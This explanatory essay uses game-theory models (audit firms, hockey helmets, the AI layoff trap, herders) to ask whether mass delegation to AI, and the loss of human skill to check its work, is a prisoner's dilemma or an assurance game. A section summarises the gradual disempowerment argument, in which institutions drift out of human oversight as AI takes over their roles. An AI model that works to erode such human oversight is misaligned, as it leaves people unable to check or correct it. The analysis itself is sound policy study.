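# Mass delegation to AI as a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

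## The two games and the question that separates them

Mass delegation to AI occurs when many people and organizations hand work and judgment to AI systems at the same time and, as a result, lose the skill to do or check the work themselves. Each may have good reasons to delegate, yet all may end up worse off. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by delegating, no matter what the others do, so restraint needs enforcement. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each party prefers to hold back if enough others do, so a shared expectation of restraint may be enough to sustain it.

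### Audit firms and their checkers

An audit firm examines a company's accounts and gives investors an opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. Suppose that several audit firms compete, and each can buy an AI system that reads contracts, matches invoices to payments and drafts the opinion. Each firm must then decide whether to keep hiring and training people who could check the accounts without the system.

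Delegation here means letting an AI system do a task or make a judgment with little or no human checking. Keeping competence ("keeping" for short) means spending the time and money to stay able to do the work, or to check it properly, without AI. A firm that keeps may still use AI all day. But it also pays trainees to spend slow months tracing entries by hand, and it pays senior staff who can recognize a wrong answer to redo a sample of the system's work. Human oversight of the AI depends on this competence. A partner's sign-off provides little oversight if nobody in the firm could have done the work. Joy Taylor of the advisory firm alliant raised this doubt in Accounting Today's *AI raising concerns of skill erosion in entry level*, asking how well accountants with no experience of the work can evaluate the AI's results.

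Real firms face a version of this choice, and their plans have shifted. *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that PwC, one of the "Big Four" accounting networks, was reducing its graduate hiring as its UK chief looked to AI. A year later, PwC UK's chief executive expected the hiring of young people across professional services to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that the Big Four are restructuring their graduate programmes. Junior jobs matter here because they also provide training. *Companies risk a CFO talent crisis by automating junior finance roles* (Birchall, 2026) describes AI replacing the entry-level work that taught generations of finance chiefs their trade.

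A firm can lose competence without noticing. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years its accountants had relied on a program that automated fixed-asset accounting. The program calculated how much value equipment and buildings lose each year and entered that loss in the accounts and on the tax forms, which follow different rules. When the firm dropped the program to simplify its IT, experienced accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the task by hand, and they had to relearn it through laborious practice. The researchers concluded from 25 interviews that such erosion can go unnoticed by both workers and managers. The study documents an actual loss of skill, though only at one firm, on one task, and with a program that predates today's AI.

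When AccComp lost the skill, its profession still had it. An expert at the national association of accounting firms told the researchers that every accountant should be able to handle depreciation. A firm in that position can hire someone, ask a competitor for a second opinion, or relearn the task against a standard that others maintain. If every audit firm delegated, there would be nobody left to hire or to teach the skill. The regulator would lose its experts too, because the inspectors who supervise auditors often come from the same firms. And if the firms all used a handful of similar AI systems, one flaw could pass through every audit in the country with no one in a position to catch it. The gradual disempowerment argument extends this worry from one profession to society's institutions in general. No single firm would cause this outcome, and most of the harm from any one firm's decision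 would fall on others, an effect economists call an externality.

### Four payoffs

The choice depends on four payoffs. Each is a firm's yearly profit in millions, adjusted for anything else the firm cares about. The figures are invented for illustration.

R is what a firm earns when all firms keep their checkers. Fees cover the cost of the checkers and investors trust audited accounts, so R is 10. P is what a firm earns when all firms delegate. Costs are lower, but competition forces firms to pass most of the saving on to clients, and undetected errors reduce the value of an audit opinion, so P is 6. S is what a firm earns when it alone keeps its checkers. It pays wages that its competitors no longer pay, it loses clients on price, and audits in general have lost their reputation, so S is 3.

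The remaining payoff, T, goes to a firm that delegates when no other firm does. The firm saves the wages and still profits from the trust that other firms earn by checking. But it also risks being the only firm to let through an error that any competitor would have caught. We first set T to 8, then to 11.

| A firm's own choice | All the others keep | All the others delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | R = 10 | S = 3 |
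| Delegate | T = 8 (assurance game) or 11 (prisoner's dilemma) | P = 6 |

With T at 8, a firm does better to keep if it expects the others to keep (10 against 8), and to delegate if it expects them to delegate (6 against 3). So all keeping and all delegating are both equilibria, meaning that no firm can do better by changing its choice alone. Every firm is better off by 4 million a year when all keep, but a profession can stay with all delegating indefinitely, because a firm that switched alone would drop from 6 to 3. This is an assurance game, with payoffs ordered R > T > P > S.

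If T rises to 11 and the other three payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, with T > R > P > S. A firm that expects the others to keep gets 10 by keeping and 11 by delegating. If it expects them to delegate, it still gets 3 by keeping and 6 by delegating. Delegating is best whatever the others do, so every firm delegates and gets 6, though each would get 10 if all of them kept.

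Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, makes the same one-number change with smaller figures. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 2 in the stag hunt and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the other payoffs are the same. He illustrates each game with two men in a rowboat. In the stag hunt, they sit side by side with one oar each. A man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, but each will gladly row if the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, they sit one behind the other, each with two oars, and they are exhausted. Both would rather get back across the lake than camp for the night, but each would rather not row, whatever his companion does.

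The two games agree on nearly everything. In both, all keeping beats all delegating, the lone keeper does worst, and a firm surrounded by delegators should delegate. In both, every firm would like its competitors to keep, whatever it does itself. They differ only on whether T exceeds R. Put as a question to an audit firm, or to anyone else: would you still delegate if everyone else held back? (Both games also assume that P exceeds S. If a lone keeper did better than one more delegator, because clients would pay dearly for the last human check, the situation would be neither game.)

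For audit firms, it is not obvious without evidence whether T exceeds R. Pressure to cut fees can push T up. *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who say that KPMG, itself a Big Four firm, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on the savings from AI and threatened to go elsewhere without a significant fee cut. The fee fell from $416,000 to $357,000, or 14%. A client who bargains like that rewards the auditor with the lowest costs. But KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well, and nothing in the episode suggests that Grant Thornton gave up human checking. Grant Thornton said publicly that good audits "rely heavily on expert human judgment". The Irish Times also reports a survey in which average audit fees rose in every European country but one. If clients and courts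 value human judgment enough to punish the one firm that gives it up, T stays below R.

### Many firms

A market rarely consists of all or nothing. Let x be the share of a firm's competitors that delegate, and suppose that the firm's payoff is the average of the two extremes, weighted by x. Keeping then pays

10(1 − x) + 3x = 10 − 7x.

A firm that delegates gets a payoff of 8(1 − x) + 6x = 8 − 2x in the assurance game and 11(1 − x) + 6x = 11 − 5x in the dilemma. The gain from delegating is this payoff minus the payoff from keeping at the same x. It is 5x − 2 in the assurance game and 1 + 2x in the dilemma.

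| Share of others delegating (x) | Keeping pays | Delegating pays, assurance game | Gain | Delegating pays, dilemma | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 8 | −2 | 11 | +1 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 7.6 | −1 | 10 | +1.4 |
| 40% | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 9 | +1.8 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 6.8 | +1 | 8 | +2.2 |
| 100% | 3 | 6 | +3 | 6 | +3 |

The payoff from each choice can be drawn as a line against x, the share of firms that delegate. All the lines slope down because each extra delegator lowers everyone's payoff, and the line for keeping falls most steeply. In the assurance game, the line for keeping starts above the line for delegating and crosses it at 40%. A firm does better to keep below this tipping share and to delegate above it. If firms drift toward the choice with the higher payoff, a market with 35% delegating moves back to none and a market with 45% moves on to all. In the dilemma, the line for delegating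 is always above the line for keeping, so there is no tipping share and firms drift toward delegation from any starting point.

At the right-hand end of the graph, where every other firm delegates, a firm gains 3 by delegating in both games. An economist who studied a fully delegated profession could not tell the games apart by measuring that gain, however precisely. The games differ at the left-hand end, where most firms do not yet delegate, but a profession that has moved away from that end no longer produces evidence of the difference. Widespread delegation is therefore only weak evidence for a prisoner's dilemma, though people readily infer one from it.

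The border between the two games is also less sharp than their names suggest. The tipping share equals (R − T) divided by (R − T) + (P − S), which is 40% when T is 8. It falls to 25% when T is 9 and to about 3% when T is 9.9. At 3%, the game is still formally an assurance game, but a few stray delegators are enough to lead everyone else to delegate. Even at 40%, a firm that thought each competitor equally likely to delegate or keep would delegate, which makes delegating the risk-dominant choice.

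Straight payoff lines and identical firms are simplifications. Real payoffs can follow curves, and curves can cross more than once. A specialist in fraud investigations has more to lose by delegating than a firm that audits hundreds of small shops, so each would have its own tipping share, and a market might settle with only some firms delegating.

### Rousseau's hunters

The stag hunt is named after a passage in the second part of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Early humans are hunting a deer, and each understands that he must stay at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, Rousseau is sure that the man would chase it and that, once he caught it, "he would have cared very little" about his companions' loss (translation as quoted in the Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag*).

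Skyrms (2001) points out in *The Stag Hunt* that the tale doesn't specify how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays, or whether other hunters might also chase the hare. Game theorists filled these gaps. In Skyrms's version for two hunters, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other man does, half a deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone brings nothing. A hunter should then stay at his post only if he thinks his partner is more than 75% likely to stay. The name "assurance game" for such situations comes from the economist Amartya Sen.

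Rousseau's hunter fits the modern stag hunt rather badly, because he leaves without scruple while his companions are still at their posts. If he believed they would stay and knew what a share of the deer was worth, he still preferred the hare, so T was above R for him and the game was a prisoner's dilemma. If he left because he expected someone else to leave first, or doubted that the deer would ever come, it may have been an assurance game. An observer who saw him chase the hare could not tell which game it was.

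### Schelling's hockey players

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the version with many players in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). The paper deals with either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each way, and it draws them as pairs of lines like those above. The hockey example comes from a 1969 *Newsweek* story. Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, but professionals still played without helmets. One of them called this foolish and said he did it "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made them wear helmets, they all would, and nobody would mind. Another, Don Awrey, announced after seeing Green that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he did not.

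The 1973 paper reports no vote, only that one player's guess about what his colleagues would accept, but people often retell the story with a vote in it. A 2005 *Taipei Times* column on Schelling's later book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* gives the stronger version, in which players left to themselves skate without helmets but almost always favor a compulsory rule in secret ballots.

Even if the players voted as the column reports, the ballots would not show which game they were playing, because in both games everyone prefers restraint by all to restraint by none and would vote for a rule requiring it. The players' reasons for not wearing helmets are more informative, but they point in different directions. Many believed that a helmet made them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. If so, a player whose opponents all wore helmets would gain an edge by taking his off, which makes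 the game a prisoner's dilemma. Others feared ridicule, or went bareheaded because everyone else did. Those reasons disappear once all players wear helmets, which makes it an assurance game. A revealing test would be to introduce the rule, wait until everyone was used to it, and then repeal it to see whether the players kept wearing helmets, as they would in an assurance game.

Vanity, the reason the Chicago star Bobby Hull gave, is harder to classify. Schelling observes that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. The league's rule changes what wearing a helmet means, and therefore its payoff, even before anyone is fined. The same could be true of an audit firm. If it is the only firm that has people recheck the AI's work, clients may think it old-fashioned or slow, but a professional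 rule would make the rechecking ordinary practice.

Schelling also asks how many must show restraint before they benefit from it, even if the rest do not join. In the audit example, keeping yields 10 − 7x, which exceeds the 6 from universal delegation when x is below 4/7. In both games, then, a group of keepers gains from its restraint once it includes about 43% of firms. In the dilemma, each member would do better still by leaving the group. In the assurance game, this is true only until the group reaches 60% of firms. Beyond that, fewer than 40% delegate, so members want to stay and the remaining firms want to join. Between 43% and 60%, the group's members therefore face the same incentives in the assurance game as in the prisoner's dilemma.

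The number of firms in a profession can also determine which game they are in. Suppose that keeping pays for itself once 50 firms do it, because 50 firms can support a common training college. A profession of 200 firms can then reach a state in which keeping sustains itself, but a profession of 40 with the same costs and benefits per firm cannot. If those 40 firms would all gain from joint restraint, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling concludes from cases like this that the prisoner's dilemma deserves less special status than it gets. He thinks the important distinction is between improvements that sustain themselves once people confidently expect them and improvements that need coercion or an enforceable contract.

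### Assurance and enforcement

The label matters because an assurance game calls for assurance and a prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement. Assurance gives a party good reason to believe that others will keep their competence, without changing that party's own payoffs. Examples include a credible public commitment or a register of firms that still train checkers. Enforcement changes the payoff of delegating through penalties, taxes or bans.

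In the assurance game, suppose every firm in a profession has delegated and earns 6. If each firm comes to believe that more than 60% of the others are about to resume training, resuming becomes its better choice too, so they all resume without anyone having to be fined. In the dilemma, the same belief changes nothing, because a firm would still gain 1 by delegating even if it were certain that none of its competitors would.

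A penalty can help there if it is large enough. A penalty below 1 million leaves the dilemma in place, while one above 3 million makes keeping the better choice whatever others do. A penalty of 2 million lowers T to 9 and P to 4, so the gain from delegating becomes 2x − 1. This gain is negative when fewer than half the others delegate and positive when more than half do, so the penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping share of 50%. A regulator who can impose only moderate penalties may therefore need assurance as well.

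A profession that treats an assurance game as a dilemma may hire inspectors and impose prohibitions it does not need, or give up on restraint because nobody has the power to enforce it. If it treats a dilemma as an assurance game, it will rely on a pledge that a firm can gain by being the first to break, and each breach increases the gain from the next. In an assurance game, the same pledge holds as long as each firm expects fewer than 40% of the others to break it. Firms cannot directly observe what share of the others are breaking it, because an audit opinion reads the same whether or not a person checked the accounts.

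## The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The usual reason for expecting a prisoner's dilemma is competition. AI does the work for less, so a firm that gives up its checkers while all its competitors keep theirs can cut its costs and take business from them.

### Competition against human oversight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human workers, officials and citizens. As AI takes over those roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Decision-makers at every level will feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

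They describe four incentives for companies to delegate to AI. AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supplies and prices, so a company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind companies that give it up, perhaps until it can no longer compete. Companies can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train and can't be copied. Employers must pay social security contributions for human workers and follow rules on wages and safety, but few such obligations apply to AI. Finally, companies and individuals who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skills it requires before AI can do the task.

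This competition could defeat even firms that sincerely want to keep their competence. Suppose that most of the owners in the audit firms' prisoner's dilemma are proud of their checkers and value that pride at 2 million a year. When all the others keep their checkers, pride raises the value of keeping from 10 million to 12 million, compared with 11 million for delegating. When all the others delegate, it raises the value of keeping from 3 million to 5 million, compared with 6 million for delegating. By their own standards, these owners are therefore in an assurance game with a tipping share of 50%. But an owner who doesn't share their pride can delegate and earn 11 million in cash while they earn 10 million, then spend the extra million on lower fees or on buying up rivals. As such firms grow, the share of the market that delegates rises, and once it passes half, even the proud owners prefer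 to delegate. Owners' preferences therefore cannot settle which game they are in if competition determines which firms survive.

The example depends on the first firm to delegate earning more than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare firms that keep strict oversight with firms that have given it up, but a firm that keeps oversight while its rivals delegate does badly in an assurance game too. Their argument leads to a prisoner's dilemma only if delegating is an advantage from the start, when clients can still choose among many firms that check their work. They expect it to be one as AI improves, but they offer no data on firms that kept or abandoned oversight. The early loss of investment in skills fits the assurance game better. A student who skips accounting because she expects AI to do the work might well have studied it if she had expected firms to keep hiring accountants.

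Their argument also gives reason to doubt that governments, which are responsible for most enforcement, would act. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence legislation and public opinion in favor of further replacement. Rules would then become harder to pass as more firms came to need them.

### The layoff model

Kulveit and colleagues assign no payoffs to firms, so readers cannot check from their paper whether T exceeds R. They can check this in the formal model from *The AI Layoff Trap*, a working paper by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University. HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* reports that in this model, firms that replace workers with AI also reduce the spending that all firms depend on, and both owners and workers end up poorer.

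The model has N identical firms that sell to the same customers. A worker can do each task for a wage w, or AI can do it at a lower cost c, so automating a task saves the firm s = w − c. The worker who loses the task recovers a fraction η of the lost wage, through a new job or through benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on these firms' products. Each automated task therefore reduces total spending by

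ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Since the firms share the market equally, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of this loss. Its rivals bear the rest.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.8, workers spend half their income in the sector, and they recover 30% of a lost wage. Then s is 0.2 and ℓ is 0.35. With five firms, each firm loses 0.07 in sales per task whenever one of them automates. Assume for now that installing AI costs nothing extra, so a firm automates either all its tasks or none. The table gives a firm's profit per task, relative to its profit when no firm automates.

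| Rivals that automate | Holding back pays | Automating pays | Gain from automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.21 | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.15 | 0.13 |

In the notation of the audit example, T is 0.13, R is 0, P is −0.15 and S is −0.28, which is the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Automating is a strictly dominant strategy, which means that it leaves a firm better off than holding back, whatever its rivals do. Each rival that automates costs the firm 0.07, but the firm loses that amount whether or not it automates too. The gain from automating is therefore always s − ℓ/N, or 0.2 − 0.07 = 0.13.

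The trap exists only when the saving s is between ℓ/N, here 0.07, and ℓ, here 0.35. Below that range, no firm would automate, because its own share of the lost sales would outweigh the saving. Above it, all firms would be better off automating together. Within it, each firm gains by automating, but all are worse off when all automate. A monopolist never falls into the trap because it bears the whole loss of 0.35. With two firms, each gains 0.025 by automating, and this gain approaches the full saving of 0.2 as the number of firms grows. The model thus predicts the worst over-automation in industries with many small competitors.

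### Why promises fail in the model

Even if the five firms promised one another to hold back from automating, and each was certain that the other four would keep their word, every firm would still automate, because the table gives a firm 0.13 for breaking its promise and 0 for keeping it.

Falk and Tsoukalas distinguish the layoff trap from a pure coordination failure, in which firms only need to agree on which equilibrium to play and communication can help them do so. They argue that the trap is an externality, which communication cannot resolve because no firm's best choice depends on what it believes about the others. They conclude that only changing the payoff of automating will work, and they propose a tax on each automated task.

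Smaller agreements fail too. If three of the five firms hold back while two automate, each of the three gets −0.14, slightly better than the −0.15 each firm gets when all five automate. Three firms are therefore enough to benefit from joint restraint, but a member that leaves the group gets −0.01. In the layoff model, members have the same reason to leave a group of any size, even one that includes all five firms, whereas a group of keepers in the audit firms' assurance game became stable once it included 60% of the firms.

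Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who defects. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work for automation. Firms cannot easily see how much of a rival's work AI does. When there are many firms, each one contributes too little to the total loss to be worth confronting. And a firm that has paid for AI and dismissed its staff will not readily reverse the decision when rivals retaliate. These points are plausible, but the model does not test them, because it covers a single period in which each firm chooses once.

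In practice a firm automates the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to hand over. The model represents this with a friction k, which makes the cost of automating a share a of a firm's tasks rise as ka²/2 per task. Each firm then automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k, while the share that would maximize the firms' joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k. The difference is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

Suppose AI costs half the wage, so s is 0.5, while ℓ stays at 0.35, N at 5 and k at 1. Each firm then automates 43% of its tasks, though all five would earn the most if each automated 15%. Rivals' choices still don't affect a firm's best choice. But the best joint outcome now includes some automation, so an agreement to automate nothing would also keep profits below their maximum.

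### What the constant gain depends on

The paper's claims about remedies have softened since it first appeared. According to the March 2026 abstract, only a tax on automation could correct the problem. By August, when Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* quoted the abstract in full, the word "only" had been removed, though the list of measures that would not eliminate the excess was much the same. The March text had already described some of those measures as partial remedies. Retraining, for example, helps workers recover more of their lost wages and so reduces ℓ. If it reduced ℓ from 0.35 to 0.15, a firm would gain 0.17 by automating, up from 0.13. Firms would still automate, but they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, because universal automation would raise each firm's profit by 0.05.

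Government policy that supports demand could have a similar effect. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) also assume that automation raises productivity while shifting income away from workers, who spend much of what they earn. They find that a central bank can turn the resulting slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy, though at some risk to its other aims in the short run. The layoff model has no central bank, but if one reliably replaced enough of the lost spending to bring the net loss per task below 0.2, automating would no longer leave the five firms worse off as a group.

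The constant gain of 0.13 also depends on wages not changing. Dismissed workers may compete for the remaining jobs and drive wages down, which reduces the saving from replacing the next worker. With AI still costing 0.8 and the other figures unchanged, the gain is 0.93w − 0.8, where w is the wage. It falls to about 0.04 when the wage drops from 1 to 0.9, and to zero at a wage of about 0.86. If widespread automation pushed wages below that level, automating would pay only while few rivals did it, and the market would settle on a mix of firms that automate and firms that don't, which game theorists call a snowdrift game. Falk and Tsoukalas include falling wages in an extension of their model and consider them a miserable cure, since firms stop automating only because people have become nearly as cheap as machines.

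Another extension strengthens the case for a prisoner's dilemma. If AI produces more per task than a worker does, a firm that automates can also take customers from its rivals. When all firms automate to the same degree, those gains in market share cancel out, but each firm still has an incentive to seek them. The extra gain shrinks as automation spreads, because total spending falls and rivals produce more, so the gain from automating is no longer constant. But the extra gain remains positive, so automating stays attractive.

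Some readers have taken the layoff model to describe fear of being left behind, which is a different motive. Unpopular Front, a political newsletter, compares the model with the economist James Crotty's work on "competitively coerced investment", in which companies spend heavily because they fear what will happen if competitors spend first. A company might think a technology is overhyped and likely to lower everyone's profits, yet buy it because its rivals are spending billions. That company would prefer to sit out if its rivals did, so its R is above its T and it is in an assurance game. But the firms in the layoff model would automate even if they knew that no rival would follow.

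### From lost customers to lost competence

The harm in the layoff model is lost spending, which is separate from lost competence. A firm could dismiss half its staff and still keep people who can check every result, or keep all its staff and lose that skill anyway. The accountants whom Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed still had their jobs when they discovered that they had forgotten how to calculate depreciation by hand. So even if the model described AI layoffs perfectly, delegation and the loss of skill might not have the same payoffs as layoffs.

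The logic of the layoff model may partly apply to lost competence. When an audit firm stops training checkers, much of the damage falls on the rest of the profession. The firm bears a small fraction of that shared loss, and the fraction shrinks as the profession grows. If almost all the harm from lost competence is shared in this way, there is good reason to expect a prisoner's dilemma.

But losing competence can also hurt the firm that loses it, and this private harm may depend on what rivals do. Suppose that in the five-firm example, a firm that delegates alone loses an extra 0.15 per task because clients compare its errors with the work of firms that still check. This loss shrinks in proportion as rivals delegate and disappears once they all have, since clients then have nobody better to turn to. The gain from delegating is now −0.02 when no rival delegates and 0.13 when all do. R is still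 0 and P is still −0.15, but T has fallen from 0.13 to −0.02. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, though a fragile one, because a firm does better to delegate as soon as one rival has.

The layoff model leaves out competence, so it cannot show how large the private loss is. According to the paper, the profit losses it predicts would require larger and faster layoffs than had occurred at the time of writing. The paper presents the trap as a weakness in how markets work, which may or may not do visible damage. If dismissed workers found better-paid jobs quickly enough, the externality would change sign and firms would automate too little.

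### Delegating or verifying

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, calls checking AI's work a prisoner's dilemma. The paper distinguishes five strategies for individual users. In *reflective augmentation*, the user challenges the AI's answers and accepts a conclusion only after working out the reasons personally. In *collaborative synthesis*, the user sets goals and limits and develops a result with the AI over many rounds. In *supervisory verification*, the user has the AI produce a draft and audits it before use. In *selective offloading*, the user hands over tasks where a mistake would matter little and checks the rest carefully. In *instrumental delegation*, the user accepts what the AI produces unless an error is obvious. Only this last strategy is delegation throughout, with little or no human checking.

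Users move between these strategies as they gain or lose trust, notice errors and feel the effort of checking. Hila expects people who care most about the quantity of their output to drift toward instrumental delegation and stay there. AI writes fluently and confidently, so its errors are hard to spot, and users see few failures that would justify checking again. Users who start out distrusting AI are more likely to settle on checking the important results. The drift toward delegation could happen to someone working alone, without pressure from competitors. To that extent, it supports the view that delegating appeals to people whatever others do.

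Hila then considers two users who each choose between responsible use (verifying when the task requires it) and delegating for speed. The table shows the payoff to the user choosing the row.

| A user's own choice | The other verifies when required | The other delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Verify when required | R | S |
| Delegate | T | P |

Hila sets T > R > P > S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone verified, people could rely on what others produced. But in a large society, one person's verifying adds almost nothing to overall reliability, so each person is tempted to skip the effort and benefit from everyone else's. Hila takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that members of large groups have little incentive to contribute to a benefit they all share. The same arithmetic applies in the layoff model, where a firm bears only 1/N of the loss it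 causes.

For small groups, such as students on a school project or start-up staff, Hila offers a different game. Each member either discloses any AI use and records where the material came from, or does neither.

| A member's own choice | The other discloses and records sources | The other does neither |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose and record sources | A | C |
| Do neither | D | B |

Here A is greater than both B and D, and B is greater than C. Each member does best to disclose if the other does and not to disclose otherwise, and both prefer that everyone disclose. These are the incentives of an assurance game, with A in place of R and D in place of T. Hila explains that members of a small group want the same good result, can talk easily, and lose a lot if someone lets the group down. Discussion also creates obligations among them.

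So the same paper contains both games, which differ in their assumed payoffs. Hila did not measure what users gain by verifying or delegating. The reasoning about group size is sensible, but it applies only to benefits that everyone shares. A lawyer who checks the citations in an AI-drafted brief protects her own case and license, and those benefits do not shrink as the profession grows. The two tables also cannot show that a larger group would turn the second game into the first, because one concerns verification and the other disclosure.

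### Lock-in and the tipping share

Hila worries most about *delegation lock-in*, in which users who would rather verify end up delegating because slower work puts them at a disadvantage "when the majority have opted-in". This is plausible, but it fits a prisoner's dilemma poorly, because there a user gains by delegating even when nobody else does. A user who verifies as long as most others do, and delegates once most others delegate, has a tipping share of about 50% and is in an assurance game.

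Hila's sources for lock-in support the same conclusion. One is Schelling's work on critical mass, which Hila illustrates with a party where nobody is dancing. One guest starts, a few others join once they have company, and eventually most of the room is dancing. Another is the economist Brian Arthur's account of how an inferior technology can win because each new user makes it more useful to the next. In both, people's choices depend on how many others have already made the same choice, whereas people follow a dominant strategy regardless of what others do.

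Hila also allows for a stable mixture, called *stratified assurance*, in which a lasting minority of users who value understanding or reliability keep verifying the AI's results and so prevent complete lock-in. "Assurance" here means this checking. If every user had the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table and acted on them, no such minority could last, because each member would gain by stopping. If the minority does last, then for some people T must be below R, or they must prefer verifying even when everyone around them delegates.

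To describe lock-in mathematically, Hila adapts a formula of Arthur's. With Q for the quality of results, C for the effort they cost, n for the number of people who delegate and r for the benefit of doing as others do, the payoff from delegating is

U(n) = Q(n)/C + rn.

As more people delegate, quality may rise at first but eventually falls, because errors spread and fewer people can detect them. Meanwhile, the benefit of conforming grows. Hila concludes that mass adoption leads to a prisoner's dilemma, in which people keep delegating even though the collective result gets worse.

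The formula alone cannot establish that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because it gives the payoff from delegating but not the payoff from verifying. Let n be the share of people who delegate, from 0 to 1, and suppose that C is 1, r is 2 and quality is 10 − 8n. Delegating then pays 10 − 6n, which falls from 10 to 4 as n rises from 0 to 1. If verifying pays 9 − 7n, the gain from delegating is 1 + n, which is always positive, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If verifying pays 10.5 − 7n, the gain is n − 0.5, so the game is an assurance game with a tipping share of 50%. In both cases, once everyone delegates, each person gets 4 and no one gains by switching alone, although each would get 9 in the first case or 10.5 in the second if everyone verified.

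## The case for an assurance game

The case for an assurance game is that parties benefit more from keeping their competence when others keep theirs. A lawyer who can still check an AI system's citations benefits more from that skill when courts, clients and colleagues expect checking than when nobody does. If the difference is large enough, most parties would keep their competence once they were sure that others would, and they delegate only because they are unsure.

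### Sen, Runge and Skyrms

Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, distinguished the two games while working on how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates the distinction. The "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the "assurance problem", each person does best to cooperate if everyone else does, and does best not to cooperate otherwise.

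Sen's condition, that every other firm keeps, is stricter than the one in the audit example, where a firm does better to keep as long as fewer than 40% of the others delegate. Suppose a profession has 200 firms and each is 99% likely to keep, independently of the rest. A firm can expect about two of the other 199 to delegate, far below 40%. But the chance that all 199 keep is about 13.5%, so a firm that needs all of them to keep has little reason for confidence. David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century, in a passage that Skyrms reads as a stag hunt. Hume wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow, because each knows that the project fails without him, but that a thousand people can hardly manage it.

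The agricultural economist Carlisle Ford Runge applied Sen's distinction to shared pastures. Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) had described herders who each add cattle until the pasture is ruined, and many readers took this for a prisoner's dilemma. In *Institutions and Common Property Externalities* (1981), Runge argued that how many cattle a herder grazes depends on what he expects the others to do. He gains by limiting his herd if he is sure they will limit theirs, but if he expects them to overgraze, he takes what he can while the grass lasts. Customs and local rules work mainly by helping each herder predict what the others will do, and they need outside enforcement only where they leave too much uncertainty. Runge added in *Institutions and the Free Rider* (1984) that the one-period prisoner's dilemma helps explain why institutions break down but not why people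 build them.

These conclusions depend on payoffs that Runge assumed. In the 1981 ranking, a herder who overgrazes alone does as badly as one who limits his herd alone. That fits Runge's other example, a couple who want to spend the evening together, better than it fits grazing. *The Causes and Consequences of the Commons Dilemma in Natural Resource Economics* (Runge 1984) instead uses a model by the economist Partha Dasgupta, in which each herder profits from his own cattle and suffers from the total number on the pasture. Runge pointed out that a herder's best herd size depends on what the others do, and inferred that herders who trusted each other would stop overgrazing.

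That inference fails in the model itself. Suppose three herders share a pasture. A herd of y cattle earns its owner 48y − 3y², and each herder also loses Y², where Y is the total number of cattle on the pasture. If each herder maximizes his own earnings, all three graze 4 cattle and earn nothing. With 2 cattle each, they would earn 48 each. But if a herder is certain that the other two will graze only 2 each, he does best with 5, which earn him 84. The assurance leads him to graze 5 cattle instead of 4, because the pasture is in better condition and he still bears only part of the damage his cattle do.

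Delegation is an assurance game only if not delegating becomes more attractive relative to delegating as more of the other parties refrain, and is the better choice when nearly all of them do. Each party's best choice can depend on what the others do without meeting these conditions.

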